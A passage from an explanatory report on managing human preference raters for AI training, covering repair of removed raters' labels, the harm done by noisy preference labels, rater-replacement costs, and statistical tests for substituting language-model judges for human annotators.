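A suspension should also have a time limit. At the survey's median pay of $15 an hour and median week of 29 hours, a week's paid suspension would cost the platform $435. Three months without pay, as in the Outlier case, would cost the worker about $5,700. Paying suspended workers also gives the platform a reason to investigate quickly.

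### Complaints about auditing firms

A developer that hires an outside firm to audit its AI may have to deal with a bad firm instead of a bad reviewer. Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, California's measure for a register of AI auditors, the state's Government Operations Agency sets up a way on its website for people to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency keeps the reports and can share them with other state agencies for enforcement.

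Such a complaint has to be about misconduct, not poor performance. Suppose a firm's reviewers catch 60% of seeded failures. If the firm reports 60%, it may be weak but it is honest, and the developer can decide whether to hire a better one. Reporting 90% would be grounds for a complaint to the register. The complainant would need the original test records to show the difference, so a developer should require its auditors to keep them.

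The register is of limited use to a reviewer who has lost her job. If her firm dismissed her for refusing to change a finding, she could report the firm, which might lead to an investigation. She would still have to rely on employment law or her contract to get back her job or her lost pay.

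## Replacing removed raters and repairing their data

When a developer removes a rater, her old labels stay in the data. The developer can keep them, give them less weight, have someone else relabel the items, or delete them. The best choice depends on why the developer removed her.

| Reason for leaving | Her past labels |
|---|---|
| The project ended, or her employer lost the contract | Keep them |
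| Her accuracy was low, but she judged honestly | Keep them with less weight |
| She misapplied one rule | Relabel the items under that rule and keep the rest |
| She stopped reading at some point | Delete the labels from then on |
| She always picked the longer answer | Relabel or delete them, since less weight would only weaken the bias |
| She copied a chatbot | Remove them from the human data |
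| She always picked the worse answer on purpose | Delete them, or reverse them if gold items confirm the pattern |

A developer can use gold items to find out when a problem began. If a rater got about 35 of 40 right each month through March and 21 of 40 in April, the developer has reason to doubt her April labels but not the earlier ones. The developer can also use gold items to check whether reversing a saboteur's labels would work. If she is right on only 5% of the gold items, reversing her labels makes them 95% accurate. If she sabotaged only half her items, she would be right about 50% of the time, and reversing her labels would gain nothing.

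The developer should archive deleted labels, because the rater may win her appeal. Researchers also need them to test filters.

### How much wrong labels harm a model

Each additional wrong label does more harm when more of the labels are already wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a smaller language model on the result. They measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often its answers beat those it gave before this training. When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% were wrong, but did harm at 50%, when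 the preferences carried no information.

The trained model had 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact figures. Gao and colleagues also tested only random errors, so their results don't show how much harm a habit such as picking the longer answer would do.

One rater's random errors usually do little damage. As calculated earlier, if a rater who supplies 1% of the labels starts guessing, the share of wrong labels might rise from 20% to 20.3%. Based on Gao and colleagues' figures, that would lower the model's win rate by less than 0.3 points.

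Later theory helps to explain the pattern. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied models that train for a limited number of steps, as language models usually do. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model will almost always identify the better answer in new pairs if the share of wrong labels, ε, satisfies

ε ≤ ½ − K × √(log N / N).

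Here *N* is the number of comparisons, and *K* is larger when the two kinds of example are harder to tell apart. A dataset with 40% wrong labels is 10 percentage points from pure guesswork, while one with 30% is 20 points away, so the first needs somewhat more than four times as many comparisons to meet the condition. This is only a rough guide, because the proof uses a simplified model of the data and the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

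By the same rule, a rater who is right 75% of the time is 25 points above chance, and one who is right 85% of the time is 35 points above it. The ratio of the squares is about 2, so two labels from the weaker rater are about as informative as one from the better rater. Deleting 10,000 honest labels from the weaker rater would lose about as much information as deleting 5,000 from the better one.

Relabelling them all would rarely be the best use of money either. Having a better rater replace a weak label adds about half as much information as having her judge a new pair, because replacing the weak label discards the information it already provided.

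Relabelling makes more sense when the old labels are misleading or when particular items matter. Suppose the removed rater supplied 1% of all labels but 60% of those on drug interactions, and that she got 40% of these wrong while her colleagues got 10% of theirs wrong. Then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% of the labels on that subject are wrong. Test sets are also worth repairing, because the developer reuses their wrong answers every time it evaluates a model.

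Some training methods tolerate wrong labels. Liu and colleagues mention filtering, loss functions designed to resist errors, and label smoothing, which treats a rater's choice as probably right instead of certainly right. A developer can also correct for a known error rate. If careful raters would prefer answer A 90% of the time, and a rater's labels are reversed at random 25% of the time, she will choose A in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of cases. The developer can then work backwards:

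(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.90.

This works only if the developer knows the error rate and every item has the same rate. General precautions against fitting the data too closely may not help. Gao and colleagues found that strengthening them did not reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it. Filtering out low-confidence preferences did help against some kinds of noise.

If the data don't record who made each label, the developer can look for doubtful labels instead of doubtful raters. Yeh and colleagues had eight reward models vote on the labels in Anthropic's early data. They reversed the 7% of labels that all eight rejected, because most of the errors they found there were plain mistakes. In the harmlessness data, they deleted pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers were often bad. They kept the rest, including disagreements about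 taste.

GPT-4o judged a model trained on the repaired data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. None of the simpler repairs tested, such as deleting every label that all eight reward models rejected, did as well. However, GPT-4o may share the reward models' preferences.

### What a replacement adds

The rater who scored 76% on 50 gold items has an estimated accuracy of 82% after shrinkage. If new hires average 84%, replacing her raises accuracy by two points, rather than the eight you would expect from her raw score. Over 10,000 labels, that is 200 fewer errors. At $2 per error, the developer saves $400, which is less than the $500 it costs to replace her in the earlier example.

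The new hire may also be worse than the current rater. In the invented pool, a new hire has a 90% chance of being good, and the current rater has a 70% chance. The swap replaces a poor rater with a good one 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time and a good one with a poor one 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of the time. It makes no difference to accuracy the other 66% of the time.

New raters also need time to learn. If the newcomer is six percentage points less accurate than usual on her first 2,000 labels, she will make 120 extra errors, which cost another $240. The swap now costs $740 in total, and each later label saves an average of 4 cents, so the developer breaks even after about 18,500 labels. At 1,000 labels a week, this takes more than four months, and many rating projects end sooner.

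If further testing confirms that the current rater is poor, with an accuracy of 75%, the average gain is nine points and the developer breaks even after about 4,100 labels.

### Overlap periods

A change of raters can look like a change in the model. Suppose a developer has its raters approve or reject a sample of the model's answers every month. If the old team approves 70% of the June model's answers and a new team approves 60% of the July model's, the model may have got worse, or the new team may be stricter.

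An overlap period can settle this. Before the old team leaves, both teams judge the same 400 answers from the June model without seeing each other's verdicts. If the old team approves 70% and the new team 62%, the new team is about 8 points stricter. The developer can then judge the model fairly by comparing the new team's own figures, 62% in June and 60% in July. If the July sample also has 400 answers, the standard error of that 2-point difference is about 3.4 points, so the developer has no good evidence that the model changed.

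The developer can also keep a fixed set of old answers and mix some of them into the queue every month. If the approval rate for these answers falls, the raters or their instructions have changed. Replacing a third of the team at a time also helps, because the new raters can be compared with those who remain.

Sometimes the old team leaves overnight, as Sama's workers in Nairobi reportedly did when Meta emptied their queues. The new team can then use the old team's instructions to judge a random sample of the items that team labelled. This works only if the developer kept both the items and the instructions.

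### How repeated removals narrow the pool

A developer that regularly removes the raters who agree least with their colleagues can gradually lose everyone with a minority view. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters are lenient about rude answers and 30 are strict. Every three months, the developer removes the 10 raters with the lowest agreement and hires 10 people, three of whom are strict. In the worst case, everyone it removes is strict for as long as enough strict raters remain:

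| After round | Strict raters out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Start | 30 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 |

Each removal leaves the remaining strict raters with fewer colleagues who share their view, so their agreement falls further and they become more likely to be removed next. Meanwhile, average agreement rises, which can hide the loss. If the entry test also rewards agreement, even fewer strict raters will join.

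Removing raters is safer when their errors are on items with a right answer. The developer should also compare removal rates between groups, using personal details that raters have volunteered. If a group makes up 30% of the pool, the developer would expect about 6 of the 20 people it removed in a year to come from that group. If 12 did, it should check which items led to their removal.

A developer can monitor the range of opinion among its raters without collecting personal details by giving each new intake the same 50 contested items and never scoring anyone on them. If the share of strict answers falls from 30% to 10% over a year, the pool has probably narrowed, although public opinion may also have changed.

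### The alternative annotator test

A developer may want to replace the rater with an AI judge, a language model instructed to label data in a person's place. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether this is justified when nobody knows the right answers. One person is left out, and the model may stand in if it matches the remaining people about as well as that person does.

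1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, she calculates the share of the remaining people who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. She counts how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
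4. She subtracts an allowance from the person's result because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. She uses a t-test to check whether the model's result is significantly higher than the person's reduced result.
6. She repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

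In this invented example, three crowd workers label 100 items, and the allowance is 0.1, or 10 points:

| Person left out | Model closer to the others | Person closer | Tie | Model's result | Person's result | p-value | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 12 | 73 | 88% | 85% | 0.007 | Yes |
| Ben | 12 | 11 | 77 | 89% | 88% | 0.012 | Yes |
| Carla | 8 | 20 | 72 | 80% | 92% | 0.65 | No |

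The model beats two of the three people and passes. Without the allowance, it would beat none of them, so passing shows only that it is not much worse than a typical rater. In the researchers' experiments, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. A developer should therefore set the allowance before seeing the results.

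### Which models pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where experts compared two chatbot conversations, a task very similar to collecting comparisons for RLHF. On SummEval, where experts scored summaries, models passed only after the researchers added four examples to the prompt.

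The results also varied within a dataset. When judging pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape. A developer should therefore test a model on each kind of judgement it will make.

The test can pass a poor rater when most items get the same score. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and a small model called Mistral passed the test for that quality because it gave the top score about as often. Across all four qualities, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. For the same reason, a model that flags nothing could pass as a safety reviewer when failures are rare. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight, and seeded cases would also expose such a model.

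The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in large rating projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, a model passes if the evidence shows that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above about 0.56 after the replacement.

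They tried 18 newer models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), though more attempts mean more chances to pass by luck. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

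The task mattered more than the choice of model or prompt. With the standard prompt, every model passed the test for opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed for hate speech, persuasion, loneliness or expert ratings of picture captions. On the loneliness data, the human labels had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with the best model's label reduced it to 0.61.

The test worked well on one set of images with known answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less informative when people disagree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had an alpha below 0.2,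 so passing on them means little.

### What a model saves and what people still have to do

The best argument for AI judges is cost. If a human label costs $1 and a model's costs 1 cent, three people can label 100 test items for $300, and the model then saves $9,900 on every 10,000 labels. Calderon and colleagues add that models don't get tired or misread the guidelines the way people do. I am less confident that models follow guidelines reliably, since changing the prompt changed some results in both studies.

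 A prompt also has to be tested and maintained, so some of the saving goes on that work.

However, a single model can repeat the same mistake on every item. A model that is right 88% of the time is better than any one of the five 80% raters in the earlier example, but worse than their majority vote, which is right 94% of the time. Asking the model five times adds little if it makes the same mistakes each time.

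Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the human raters. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score. If four of five raters always pick the longer answer, a model that does the same will get that score. A pool that has lost its strict raters will likewise favour a lenient model.

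Testing groups of raters separately can reveal part of this problem. On DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset, four models passed when Omar and colleagues combined all the raters. Only one of the four, the fairly small Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A developer can run this check only if it still has enough raters in each group.

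An AI judge may also rate text like its own too highly, which is a particular concern if the judge comes from the same family as the model in training. To check for this bias, a developer can collect 100 pairs, each with a human answer and a model answer that experts consider equally good. An unbiased judge would choose the model's answer in about 50 pairs, and rarely in more than 60. If the judge being tested chooses it in 70, the developer should use a different judge or keep people on that task.

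People also have to repeat the test whenever the judge, its prompt, the guidelines or the kind of answer it judges changes. Between tests, experts can re-judge a random 2% of the model's labels. A developer that dismisses all its raters will have nobody to do either, and new hires would need training before their labels were a reliable standard.

Yeh and colleagues instead suggest that raters recheck a label when every reward model disagrees with it, and that the developer assign more people to items that divide the models and fewer to items on which they agree. In Anthropic's data, all eight models rejected the human label on 7% of items and accepted it on 37%. They were divided on the other 56%, so more than half of the items would still need extra raters.
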